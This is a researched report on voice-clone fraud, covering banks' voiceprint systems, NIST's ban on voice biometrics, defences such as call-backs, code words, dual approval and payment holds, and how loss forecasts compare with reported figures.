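When clones make up a very small share of calls, genuine callers outnumber them so heavily that the detector's false-alarm rate matters far more than its detection rate. If only one in ten fraudulent calls used a clone, the same detector would catch 99 clones and wrongly flag about 7,500 genuine customers, so 1.3% of its alarms would be correct.

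In Chandra and colleagues' test, 89% of the clips flagged by the best commercial detector were fake, but about four in ten of all the clips were fake. The published results imply that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 7% of the real clips. At the same rates, a bank that received 750,000 calls, 1,000 of them from clones, would catch 840 of the clones and wrongly flag about 52,000 calls from real customers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right.

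A bank can raise the detector's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more clones. How many false alarms it can tolerate depends on what it does after an alarm. Asking 7,490 customers one more security question is a nuisance, but blocking their accounts would cause far more trouble than most frauds.

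## What banks, agencies and standards bodies did about voiceprints

Banks and government agencies brought in voiceprints to replace PINs and security questions, and they still defend voiceprints by comparing them with those older checks.

### Why institutions adopted voiceprints

Before the Australian Taxation Office introduced voiceprints, its staff spent 75,000 hours a year checking callers' identities, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Taxation Office deploys Nuance voice authentication services in call center*. The office received about nine million calls a year and staff had to check identity in about 75% of them, so each check took about 40 seconds. Biometric Update later reported that the average enquiry was 48 seconds shorter after the office introduced voiceprints. That is more than the whole check had taken, so the two figures probably cover different calls. Centrelink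 took 28 million calls a year and spent only $2 million on its system, according to iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics*.

Forgotten passwords were another reason to adopt voiceprints. The American broker Schwab promoted its Schwab Voice ID with the promise "No more PINs, no more personal questions" in material with a 2014 copyright date. In February 2016, HSBC announced voice and fingerprint checks for some 15 million British customers (Zillman 2016, *HSBC Wants Its Customers to Embrace ‘Biometric Banking’*). Lloyds followed in 2018, and its head of telephone banking told Biometric Update that people struggled to remember the hundreds of passwords they used.

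Voiceprints also made fraud harder. A criminal with stolen personal data could answer security questions for thousands of customers, but in 2016 could not easily sound like any of them. HSBC UK (2021) announced that Voice ID had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year and that the rate of attempted fraud had halved. Behr, in *HSBC Voice ID System Cuts Telephone Banking Fraud in Half*, adds that the system had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million. That is about £23,000 a call, which may reflect account balances more than what the callers could have taken. Some of the fraudsters may also have moved on to customers without a voiceprint. Even so, the system probably stopped many callers who could answer the security questions but did not sound like the customer.

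In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got past HSBC's Voice ID and into the reporter's account by imitating his voice. HSBC told Biometric Update that it would review the system's sensitivity, but that Voice ID had proved more secure than PINs and passwords.

### Keeping the voiceprint

HSBC's position has hardly changed since. Its web page *Voice ID*, still online in July 2026, says fraudsters may steal a security number "but they can't replicate your voice". HSBC also calls Voice ID "a new technology" there and promises enrolment in branches "once it's launched", so it has probably not revised the text in years.

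In 2023, Vice used a cloned voice to get into a Lloyds account. Lloyds told Vice that Voice ID was optional and safer than checks based on what a customer knows (IT Brew, 2023). The bank was still enrolling customers in November 2026, and Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* still included the assurance that "only you" could get account information with your voice.

Halifax belongs to the same group. Its *Voice ID* lists what customers can do through the automated phone service: transfer money, pay bills, change standing orders, and order a replacement card or PIN. Halifax may ask for further proof of identity before some of these, but the list doesn't mention any.

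HSBC, Lloyds and Halifax all use the phrase "My voice is my password", so a fraudster could prepare one recording in a customer's voice and try it at all three. Ulster Bank's Voice ID needs no set phrase and recognises customers once they start talking to staff. A fraudster there would have to hold a conversation in the cloned voice, most likely with live voice conversion, which is harder than playing a file.

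In Australia, Cyber Daily reported in 2023 that 3.8 million Centrelink customers and 7.1 million tax office customers had used voiceprints. After a Guardian Australia reporter used a voice clone to get into his own Centrelink account, Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, called the system "secure, accurate, and reliable". According to HR Career's *Voice tool fooled*, the agency would not comment on whether it would change or remove the system. In March 2026 Services Australia was still inviting callers to enrol. The tax office (ATO) published its *Privacy notice* for voiceprint users on 23 January 2026.

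Some institutions are adopting voiceprints for the first time. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *AI fraud drives banks toward biometric identity defenses* reported that UK Credit Union, an American lender, would use voice authentication from Illuma. Illuma offers deepfake detection as an optional addition.

### Using the voice with other proof

Santander combines the voiceprint with the customer's phone. When it announced the system, Santander said customers could prove their identity by calling from a unique phone number and repeating a short phrase. FF News explains that this pairs something the customer is, the voice, with something the customer owns, the phone. A customer who calls from another number has to give a security number as well as a personal ID or card number.

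According to Santander's *Telephone Banking*, online in August 2025, Voice ID will recognise an attempt to play a recording. In 2024, however, the system had accepted a recording of Vahl's cloned voice that she played from an iPad at home. The registered phone was therefore more useful protection than Voice ID, since a criminal would have had to steal it or fake its number without Santander noticing.

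Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026) describes a system that analyses the phone company, the device and the network, and checks background noise to tell a live caller from a synthetic recording. Customers may still need a PIN for riskier transactions. Mike Uhlenkamp, who runs Schwab's voice products, says that if a fake caller sounds like a customer, "the technology knows it's not". He gives no error rates, and research detectors often fail on new cloning software. The noise check may not help much, because a fraudster can play a clone aloud in an ordinary room, as Vahl did.

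Wells Fargo's *Voice Verification* describes the voiceprint as an option that works "in combination with other identifiable information". The bank does not specify what information, so it is hard to judge how much protection this adds. *Voice Identification*, from the private bank C. Hoare & Co., calls the technology an added layer that complements the bank's existing checks.

Whether a bank relies on a voice alone or combines it with other proof is partly a matter of wording. HSBC and Lloyds also ask for account details before the phrase, but an account number is hardly a secret. The bank uses it to find the right voiceprint, and it does little to prove who is calling.

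### No withdrawals among the best-known users

None of the banks and agencies that drew most attention had publicly withdrawn its voiceprint service by the dates in this table.

| Institution | Still offering voiceprints in | What the system uses besides the voice |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | July 2026 | Account or card number |
| Lloyds Bank | November 2026 | Account details |
| Santander | August 2025 | Call from the registered phone number |
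| Schwab | June 2026 | Signals from the device, phone company and network; sometimes a PIN |
| Wells Fargo | November 2026 | Unspecified identifying information |
| ATO | January 2026 | Not stated for later calls |
| Services Australia | March 2026 | Customer number |

Other institutions may have dropped voiceprints without announcing it. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports a spring 2025 survey of 125 banking and payments executives. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted their processes, another 47% were preparing for attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered deepfakes of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many institutions changed their voice checks.

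### What officials asked for

In 2023, US senators asked leading banks how they planned to counter deepfake voice fraud. Forrest (2024), in *Challenges in voice biometrics*, mentions the questions as a sign of how worried people had become. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, it recommended phasing out voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. Neither the senators' questions nor OpenAI's advice required banks to change anything. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, warned banks about deepfake fraud, emphasizing fake identity documents.

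The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has the clearest rule. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, final since 31 July 2025, contain the sentence "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST permits fingerprints and faces only alongside a physical device that the person holds, and it doesn't permit voiceprints even with one.

NIST's general reasons for limiting biometrics apply strongly to voices. A biometric is not a secret, since others can often obtain it without the owner's consent. NIST's limit of one wrongly accepted impostor in 10,000 does not account for deliberate impersonation, so a voiceprint system could meet it and still accept most clones.

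The guidelines also limit repeated attempts. Unless a system can detect fakes, NIST allows five failures in a row, then imposes a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try and stops the biometric check after 50 failures. These limits would not protect a weak voice check, because a clone that succeeded one time in ten would almost certainly get in within 50 independent attempts.

NIST also requires a system that checks a biometric sample on a central computer, as a bank's does, to first authenticate the microphone or device that captures it. A bank usually can't do this for an ordinary telephone, and a fraudster can feed an audio file straight into the line.

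NIST writes these rules for US government systems, so private banks and foreign agencies can ignore them. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms, ruled on a bank's use of voiceprints in early 2026. Its decision, *DRN-5929733*, concerned a customer of first direct, HSBC's telephone bank, who had failed its voice check and blamed his regional accent. The ombudsman thought poor reception might have contributed, and found the bank's reliance on Voice ID neither unfair nor unreasonable because a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". The customer had not complained about cloning, but the tests on British banks had already shown that a voice can be imitated.

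The European Central Bank has put pressure on banks over AI, but not over voiceprints. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the large banks it supervises and asked each for an action plan by 31 October (Buch 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Her main concern was AI that finds and exploits software flaws. She listed multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof, among the basic controls, but she did not mention voices, so a bank could do everything in the letter and still use voiceprints.

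### How strong the banks' defence is

The banks are probably right that a voiceprint is more secure than security questions alone. Criminals can get the answers to those questions in bulk from data breaches, whereas to clone voices they need a recording of each customer. Suitable recordings are much easier to find now that a few seconds of audio is enough, but the fraudster still has to match each voice to an account.

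Checking the phone as well makes the attack harder. If a clone passes the voice check half the time and a fraudster can steal or fake the registered phone for one customer in a hundred, the attack succeeds for one customer in 200, provided the two are unrelated. But they may well be related, because a stolen, unlocked phone often contains voice messages from its owner that the thief can use to clone the voice. The voice check then adds much less protection.

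A bank that recognises a customer's phone could ask for either a voiceprint or a PIN as a second check, so comparing those two is more useful than comparing voiceprints with security questions, as banks tend to do. A thief can't make a PIN from a voice message, but a customer may forget it or be tricked into revealing it. Jim Mortensen of the research firm Datos Insights told American Banker that banks were combining voice with a PIN or a security question.

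Some customers, however, cannot rely on a PIN instead. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5199685* describes a Santander customer who cannot remember the answers to security questions because of learning difficulties. Voice ID had recognised him on 154 of 164 occasions. When it failed in August 2024, he could not answer the adviser's questions, and the adviser suggested trying Voice ID again or taking identification to a branch. The ombudsman found that Santander had acted reasonably. Without Voice ID, he would face the questions or a trip to a branch every time. But his failure rate of about 6% is slightly above the 5% maximum that NIST recommends for biometric systems, so even customers who depend on a voiceprint need another way to prove their identity.

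### Whether clones have emptied accounts

There is little public evidence that a cloned voice has got past a bank's voiceprint check and cost a customer money. Forrest writes that criminals have used AI voice clips to get into financial accounts, but he names no case, and his company, iProov, sells face checks as an alternative. Lloyds and Santander said after journalists' tests that they had seen no such fraud. Goldstein and Sattar, who have a commercial interest in the threat, wrote in August 2026 that many institutions still saw deepfake voice fraud as emerging rather than fully operational.

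Fraudsters may have easier ways into an account than copying a customer's voice, such as persuading the customer to hand over a login. Zack Rosebrock, who directs research into electronic crime at Schwab, says that as financial institutions have improved their defences, criminals have tried to manipulate clients into giving them access.

Losses to voice clones could also go unnoticed, since a successful clone looks like an ordinary login, but banks could investigate this. HSBC says it records all its telephone banking calls, so it could run a clone detector on the calls that preceded reported thefts. False alarms would matter much less than in a check on every caller, because the bank would examine only a small number of suspicious calls.

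## Call-backs, code words and payment controls

Better voice clones are harder for people and banks' clone detectors to catch, but they don't make call-backs less effective. Suppose a mother hears what sounds like her daughter saying she has been kidnapped. She can hang up and ring her daughter's own number, and if her daughter answers from her desk at work, the mother knows the first call was fake. A fraudster can't get past this check with cloning software alone.

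| Check | What a fraudster needs besides the voice |
|---|---|
| Call-back to a known number | Control of the real person's phone or account, or a victim who rings a number the fraudster supplied |
| Family code word | The word, or a listener who doesn't ask for it |
| Personal question | Facts about the family that aren't online |
| Approval by two people | A second employee who trusts the first, or who hears the same fake call |
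| Delay before payment | A story that holds up for as long as the delay |

### Ringing back

Friends Against Scams, a campaign by Britain's National Trading Standards, advises people to hang up and call back on a number they already have, from a different phone if possible. Fraudsters can sometimes keep the line open after the victim thinks the call has ended, so that they answer when the victim dials the right number. When the caller claims to work for a bank, people in Britain can dial 159, which connects them to their own bank.

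IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* reports that a man called Carol Colacicco of Meriden, Connecticut, said her daughter was under arrest after a serious car crash, and asked for $25,000. Colacicco heard a woman crying in the background and thought she caught the word "Mom". The man said that police had confiscated her daughter's phone and that calling it was pointless. Colacicco called anyway, her daughter picked up at work, and the scam was over within 15 minutes. The article treats the voice as AI, but one sobbed word is weak evidence for that, and the call-back would have exposed a human accomplice just as quickly.

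Sharon Brightwell, in Florida, heard almost the same story. According to Malwarebytes' *‘Car crash victim’ calls mother for help and $15K bail money* (2025), the sobbing caller said police had taken her phone, and then a man posing as the caller's attorney took over. Brightwell paid thousands of dollars. People need to know to ring their relative's own number even when the caller says nobody will answer.

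A call-back verifies nothing if the fraudster supplied the number, as when Schildhorn called the "court". An employee would be fooled in the same way by calling a lawyer on the number given in an e-mail, as the lawyer impersonators described in the Manhattan indictment would have wanted. Looking up the law firm's switchboard number takes a minute longer and would probably reach the real lawyer.

Some callers prevent the call-back by keeping the victim on the line. Arshad reports that the man who called Del Mastro, the mother in Martinez, asked whether anyone was with her and told her not to speak. Her husband helped send the money, so a second phone was probably available, and a text message to the daughter would have exposed the fraud hours earlier. But a parent who believes a cartel is listening may be too afraid to send one.

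A call-back can also fail without any trick by the fraudster. If the daughter is in a meeting and doesn't answer, her mother will be more frightened than before. Colacicco and her daughter have since turned on location sharing, which gives them another way to check. A fraudster who has hijacked someone's WhatsApp account, as in the Hong Kong case, can answer any message sent back to that account. The check therefore has to use a different channel from the request.

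### Code words and personal questions

Relatives can agree on a code word in advance and ask for it when someone calls in trouble and needs money. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends this. The bureau repeated the advice in a later warning about kidnappers who send fake "proof of life" videos, according to TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI*. In the 2024 notice, the FBI also suggested listening closely to the caller's tone and word choice, which is much weaker advice because unsuspecting listeners accept most clones.

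Evidence that code words work is anecdotal. In March 2023 a grandmother commented on an FTC web page that she had received several calls from supposed grandsons and agreed on a code sentence with the real ones. She wrote that callers now hang up when she asks for it. Her account is unverified, and in early 2023 the callers may well have been impostors using their own voices, but a caller with a cloned voice would not have known the sentence either.

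A code word works only if the listener remembers to ask for it. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, Hany Farid says he likes the idea, provided that people have the "clarity of mind" to use it. He and his wife test each other now and then because a word that nobody uses is easy to forget. The digital-rights group EFF warns that people forget basic things in a panic and suggests writing the word down, since a phone scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find it. These are sensible guesses, but published accounts of scam calls don't seem to include anyone who had a code word and forgot it, perhaps because so few families have one.

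Families also leak their code words. An editor at Scientific American proposed a question and answer to her relatives, and one of them immediately typed the answer into a group text. Anyone who hijacked a phone or account in that group could have read it. A fraudster could also first call a daughter in her mother's cloned voice and ask for the code word. Another editor and his brother avoid this with an app that generates six-digit codes. One brother gives the first three digits and the other replies with the last three. The code soon changes, so an overheard one is little use.

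In an emergency scam, the supposed lawyer or kidnapper who takes over the phone can say that the daughter is too upset to give the code word. The family therefore needs a rule for a missing answer as well as a wrong one, and the safest is to pay nothing until someone has reached her directly. A real daughter in trouble might also forget the word, so a wrong answer is a reason to call back but doesn't prove that the caller is an impostor.

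Personal questions need no preparation, and one ended the attempted fraud against Ferrari. EFF suggests asking for a cat's name or when the two people last saw each other. The second is probably better, because the cat's name may be on Instagram. A fraudster who controls a relative's message account may be able to find either answer in the chat history. Asking also gives the listener a moment to think, which EFF considers a benefit.

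### How many people take the advice

In March 2026 the security company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In its press release, Malwarebytes (2026) reported that 13% had created a family code word. *Face Value* (2026), the web page for the full report, gives 18% without explaining the difference. That page also gives 18% for people who had asked websites to remove their data, so one number may be a copying error. Either way, more than four in five had no code word, although 81% feared that someone would steal a family member's likeness. The survey did not test whether those who had a word would remember to ask for it.

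Fear of cloned calls may also be more common than the calls themselves. The British bank Starling encourages customers to agree on a phrase with friends and family. Its *Safe Phrases* page cites a 2024 poll in which 28% of Britons believed a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, but adds that the bank's own customers have not reported voice cloning as a problem. As in McAfee's survey, many of that 28% had probably received ordinary scam calls.

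Friends Against Scams claims that someone who has heard of voice cloning is very hard to scam with it, and AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) makes a similar claim about scams in general, but neither cites a trial. Experiments on training people to hear the difference between real and cloned voices found little or no benefit, but hanging up and calling back is a different skill. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, recommends practising a code word regularly, and companies could rehearse call-backs just as they send staff fake phishing e-mails. Until someone measures the results, the case for call-backs and code words rests mostly on reasoning about what a fraudster can and can't obtain. That reasoning is strong on whether the check works, but much weaker on whether a terrified person will carry it out, since DeStefano would not believe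 even the other mothers who told her that her daughter was safe.

### Two approvers and a waiting period

A firm can have one employee enter a payment and a second release it, which U.S. Bank recommends for all payments. Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026), a guide for corporate clients, goes further, recommending that nobody have sole authority to pay, that staff confirm requests through an independent channel, and that urgent payments and new recipients go through the normal controls. A back-office check of this kind saved the New York investment firm in the Manhattan case.

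A second approver is useful only if they find something out for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster can fool any one employee with probability p, and that the second approver simply trusts the first with probability d. The payment then goes through with probability

p × (d + (1 − d) × p)

If p is 0.2 and the approver checks every request (d = 0), the fraud succeeds 4% of the time. If the approver approves 70% of requests without checking, it succeeds about 15% of the time, not far below the 20% for a single employee. A second approver also adds little protection when both employees rely on the same impostor for assurance, as would have happened at Arup if a second approver had joined the same fake video call.

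Fraudsters demand secrecy, as with the non-disclosure agreements in the Manhattan case, to stop a second person from checking the payment. A firm can deal with this in advance by telling staff that no confidentiality agreement covers payment checks and that even the chief executive cannot get an exception. Citi warns that approval processes alone are usually not enough, because attackers design their stories to win exceptions.

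A waiting period before large or first-time payments gives someone time to make the other checks. For households, Friends Against Scams suggests waiting at least an hour before answering any urgent request for money. The wait helps only if the person can use it to check the request. Del Mastro was on the phone for more than five hours and still lost the money, because she couldn't safely call her daughter. In a company, a one-day hold on payments to any new recipient could be more effective, since the real chief executive will probably turn up or answer an e-mail during the day. The hold will not help if the employee has promised to say nothing.

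Banks can also delay payments. In October 2024 Britain changed its payment rules to let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Holding a payment works much better than trying to recover the money afterwards. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), which represents corporate treasury staff in the United States, surveys its field every year. According to AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes*, only 30% of the organisations that lost money to payment fraud recovered more than three-quarters of it, and 20% recovered nothing.

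There seems to be no published figure for how often staff skip their firm's rules. Existing surveys ask managers about readiness instead. In a 2024 survey cited by FS-ISAC, six in ten executives said their firms had no protocols for deepfakes. In SAS's *Study*, which reports a 2026 survey of anti-fraud professionals, only 7% considered their organisations more than moderately prepared for fraud that uses AI. Both figures probably overstate firms' exposure, because a company with no deepfake policy may still require a call-back and two signatures, which work whatever technology the caller uses.

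### The IT help desk

Help desks reset passwords for staff who can't log in, so a fraudster who fools one can get into a company's systems without asking anybody for money. FS-ISAC includes help-desk workers among the people a fraudster might target with an executive's cloned voice. But the caller can just as easily pose as an ordinary employee whose voice the help desk has never heard, and then cloning that voice doesn't help.

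In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, accused its contractor Cognizant of resetting passwords for a caller in 2023 without asking for proof of identity. Clorox's account doesn't depend on voice cloning. The company put the resulting damage at about $380 million. Cognizant rejected the blame, saying it had provided only a narrow help-desk service.

A help desk agent can verify a caller by hanging up and ringing the number in the staff directory, or by sending a code to the employee's registered phone. But people often ring a help desk because they have lost or replaced that phone. The agent then needs a slower check, such as contacting the employee's manager through the directory or asking the employee to come in with identification. Agents at a help desk that promises quick answers will be tempted to skip this check, especially when the caller sounds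 senior and annoyed.

### What phone companies can check

Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, including a bank's or a relative's. A set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN is meant to prevent this. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, with one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they have the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows neither and is just passing the call on. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the grade to label or block the call. The United States required its large phone companies to adopt the system by the end of June 2021. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to introduce a similar system for the time being.

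The signature can disappear when a call crosses older telephone equipment, and calls from abroad often arrive with the lowest grade or none. The larger gap is that an A grade applies to the number, not the person speaking, so a fraudster who buys an ordinary phone line can get one. Del Mastro and Colacicco both answered calls from numbers they didn't know, so even perfect caller ID would not have helped them. It would help most with calls that appear to come from the daughter's own phone.

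Ignoring calls from unknown numbers is a cruder defence, and many people don't use it. In AARP's survey, 21% of American adults said they answered calls from strangers at least half the time (25% of those under 50 and 16% of older people).

Phones can also warn people during a call. In late 2024 Google began testing software on its Pixel phones that detects conversation patterns typical of scams, such as a demand for gift cards, and alerts the user. Because the software relies on the conversation rather than the voice, a better clone doesn't defeat it. But Google left it off by default, and it doesn't run on calls from saved contacts, so a fraudster who fakes a relative's saved number would avoid it. It is unknown how many payments such warnings prevent.

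### Checking the recipient and sharing the loss

Since 2020 the main British banks have compared the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, a check called confirmation of payee. The European Union has required something similar since October 2025. Such a check would catch a payment meant for a known supplier but going to a stranger, which is how Media Markt lost its money to a false Electrolux account. But the caller can get past it by giving the account holder's true name and explaining that this is, for example, a bail agent or a new subsidiary. The check also doesn't cover couriers collecting cash, bitcoin kiosks or cash pick-ups in Mexico, which have been the usual routes in family scams.

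Since 7 October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund individuals, very small businesses and small charities that fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The regulator had originally planned a limit of £415,000. The victim's bank pays the refund and recovers half from the bank that received the money, so both banks now save money by stopping a fraud. Previously, the receiving bank had little to lose when a customer's account collected stolen payments.

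The refund covers transfers between British accounts, so it excludes cash, most cryptocurrency payments and money sent abroad. A company the size of Arup would not qualify. The bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Banks worry that people who expect a refund will take less care. That may be true of someone buying a phone from a stranger online, but a parent who thinks their daughter is screaming is unlikely to consider refund rules. In the United States, banks generally don't have to refund a payment that the customer made, and Del Mastro told ABC7 that she didn't expect to get her $5,400 back.

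Some victims never make the payment themselves. National Trading Standards has seen criminals record people during friendly "survey" calls and use cloned voices to fake their agreement to payments. Call-backs and code words don't help here, because the victim doesn't receive the fraudulent call. Friends Against Scams advises people to be wary of surveys that ask for personal details, and says customers can ask their bank to turn off its voice check.

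Under a Singapore law in force since 1 July 2025, police can order banks to restrict a person's account if they reasonably believe the person is about to pay a scammer, even if the person insists on paying. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. They are supposed to issue one only after persuasion has failed, and the person can still ask for money for living expenses. The burden falls on customers, who temporarily lose control of their savings, whereas the British rule puts it on banks. Singapore's rules for sharing losses between banks, phone companies and customers cover certain phishing scams, but not payments the victim authorised.

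The Singapore power suits frauds that run for weeks, such as a fake police investigation or an online romance, because relatives have time to notice and report them. Colacicco's call was over in a quarter of an hour, before any police force could have obtained a restriction order.

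## What forecasters predicted and what happened

Researchers predicted fraud with cloned voices before anyone had documented a case. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of attacks that AI already allowed or might allow within five years. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had yet used AI in an attack. They expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech, because most people can't mimic a particular voice and software was becoming able to. They saw "no obvious reason" why such speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording.

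Forecasters also explained why such attacks should spread. An attacker usually has to choose between a few tailored attacks and many crude ones, because tailoring takes skilled labour. If software does that work cheaply, more people can carry out tailored attacks, each of them can do so more often, and poorer targets become worth the trouble.

Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted the kind of misuse and roughly when it would happen. The British energy company received the call in March 2019, 13 months after their report. Even if a human mimic made that call, ElevenLabs was offering cloned voices to the public just before the five-year forecast period ended. They overestimated how quickly outsiders could copy new methods. They wrote that people reproduce many new AI algorithms within days or weeks, but Jemine took about a year to rebuild Google's voice cloner. They did not estimate losses,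 so nobody can compare their forecast with the actual amount.

In February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, police and government for a two-day workshop on future crime. They rated 18 criminal uses of AI by harm, profit, ease of carrying out and difficulty of stopping, looking up to 15 years ahead. The ranking, published in 2020, put audio and video impersonation first. The delegates imagined criminals video-calling elderly people while posing as their children, or phoning to ask for access to secure systems. They thought a change in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence.

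The delegates' examples resemble later cases, and call-backs and code words are changes in behaviour. But they expected impersonation for money to be easiest against individuals, while firms have had the largest documented losses. They had no category for long investment scams, which account for most of the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints. Their ranking can't be checked against the size of the losses, since the most worrying of 18 crimes might cost millions or billions.

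In August 2020, Techdirt's *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* said the next big financial crime might involve deepfakes. If investigators in the United Arab Emirates are right about the Hong Kong branch manager's call, such a crime had already happened, but the public didn't learn of it until the following year.

Microsoft's VALL-E paper brought a new round of warnings in January 2023. The paper, by Wang and colleagues, listed impersonation and fooling voice identification as risks, and Tech Monitor reported that security experts expected more realistic phishing. In March the FTC told families "Don't trust the voice". An AARP podcast that year was more cautious, describing the evidence so far as "scattered anecdotes". The main dissenter was a TechCrunch writer, who in *VALL-E’s quickie voice deepfakes should worry you, if you weren’t worried already* called the benefits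 to criminals "dubious" because simple scams were already so easy.

Journalists used cloned voices to get past two voiceprint systems that same year, so the warning about voice identification was right about what was possible. There is still little public evidence that anyone has emptied an account this way. Families reported emergency scams no more often in 2024 than in 2020 and 2021, which supports TechCrunch's view for the first two years, but reported losses rose sharply in 2025.

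### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The $40 billion includes fraud committed without AI, since the 2023 starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded that year for internet crime of every kind.

Deloitte's staff scored how exposed each of the FBI's 26 crime types is to generative AI. They then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The forecast therefore covers all fraud, with AI as an assumed cause of the growth. The table applies Deloitte's stated growth rate of 32% a year and compares the result with the FBI's totals.

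| Year | Forecast path | All losses reported to the FBI | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | Not counted |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion | Not counted |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2026 | $28.3 billion | | |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | | |

Total losses have followed the forecast closely so far. They grew 26% in 2025 and would now have to grow about 38% a year to reach $40 billion by 2027.

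However, the match is weak evidence of AI's effect on fraud. Even if no complaint in 2023 had involved AI, losses from complaints that mention it would account for only about a tenth of the $8.4 billion rise since then. Counting victims who didn't notice the AI would increase that share. But cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia largely run it with forced labour.

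Deloitte also estimated that, in its aggressive scenario, e-mail fraud using generative AI could total $11.5 billion by 2027. If that is a yearly figure, losses from business email compromise (BEC) would have to almost double in 2026 and again in 2027. They rose by about 3% in total between 2023 and 2025. Losses below the aggressive scenario would not refute Deloitte's main forecast, but the e-mail estimate is the part of the forecast closest to cloned-voice fraud against firms.

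### A model of the losses

None of these forecasts separates the steps between finding a recording and keeping the money. A simple model does:

losses = n × a × b × p × m × k

- n is the number of people the fraudsters try to reach.
- a is the share of them for whom usable reference audio of the relative or executive exists.
- b is the share of those called who believe the voice.
- p is the share of believers who pay.
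- m is the average payment.
- k is the share of the money that the fraudsters keep after banks and police have stopped or recovered some of it.

Cloning from shorter recordings mainly raises a. If nothing else changes, doubling a doubles the losses. But n × a is only the number of cloned calls that fraudsters could make. They can't make more calls than their staff have time for, or collect from more victims than their couriers and bank accounts can handle.

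Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang finds phone numbers and relatives' names for 10,000 families a month. Of the people who hear a clone, 40% believe it, and 10% of those who believe it pay. The average payment is $5,000, and the gang keeps 80%, so each cloned call brings the gang $160 on average. The table shows the gang's monthly income with no limits, with enough staff for only 2,000 calls, and with both that staff limit and enough couriers for only 50 payments.

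| Recording needed | Families with usable audio | No limits | Staff for 2,000 calls | Staff for 2,000 calls, couriers for 50 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 3 seconds | 6,000 | $960,000 | $320,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 second | 6,500 | $1,040,000 | $320,000 | $200,000 |

Cutting the recording needed from 20 minutes to one minute multiplies the gang's income by 20 in every column, because the gang is short of recordings. Cutting it to three seconds makes six times as many families available, but income only doubles if staff are short, and rises by a quarter if couriers are short too. With either limit, cutting it to one second doesn't increase income further, and could reduce it, since clones from very short clips tend to be less lifelike and fewer people may believe them.

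### Who became a target at each stage

When the amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice fell from hours to minutes, executives and politicians became exposed, because one long interview was then enough. The calls to the British energy company and the Hong Kong branch fit this stage, if the voices were clones. After that, fraudsters who wanted to imitate a chief executive were rarely short of recordings. The model therefore predicts that three-second cloning would increase boss fraud very little. BEC losses have been nearly flat since 2023, which is consistent with that prediction.

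Private people became exposed to voice cloning when the length of recording needed fell from minutes to seconds. For this group, the model predicts more family emergency scams after 2023 if a lack of recordings had been limiting scammers. It may not have been, because an accomplice who can sob convincingly needs no recording. The rise in reported losses in 2025 is only weak evidence that scammers had been limited in this way.

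Reducing the required recording below a few seconds exposes few additional people. Anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking or recorded a voicemail greeting has probably supplied three seconds already, and a cloner that needs only one second adds no risk for someone with no recordings online. Further progress will probably matter more through improvements other than shorter recordings. Software that copes with noise raises *a* by making more of the existing clips usable. Better accents and more natural live conversation raise *b*.

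### Why losses have not followed the software

Criminals may need time to adopt new tools. The Manhattan scheme allegedly began 18 months after ElevenLabs released its cloning tool, and prosecutors unsealed the charges two years after that, so public cases tend to reflect old tools. There are signs that criminals are adopting newer ones. *The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an August 2026 talk in which Eric Huber, who works on disrupting criminals at TD Bank, showed Editone, a program that drafts replies to fraud victims and has built-in voice cloning. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security firm Human Security that AI was making it much easier to start a phone farm for scams. If delay is the explanation, losses to family emergency scams should keep rising quickly, and police should begin to find cloned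 recordings on suspects' devices.

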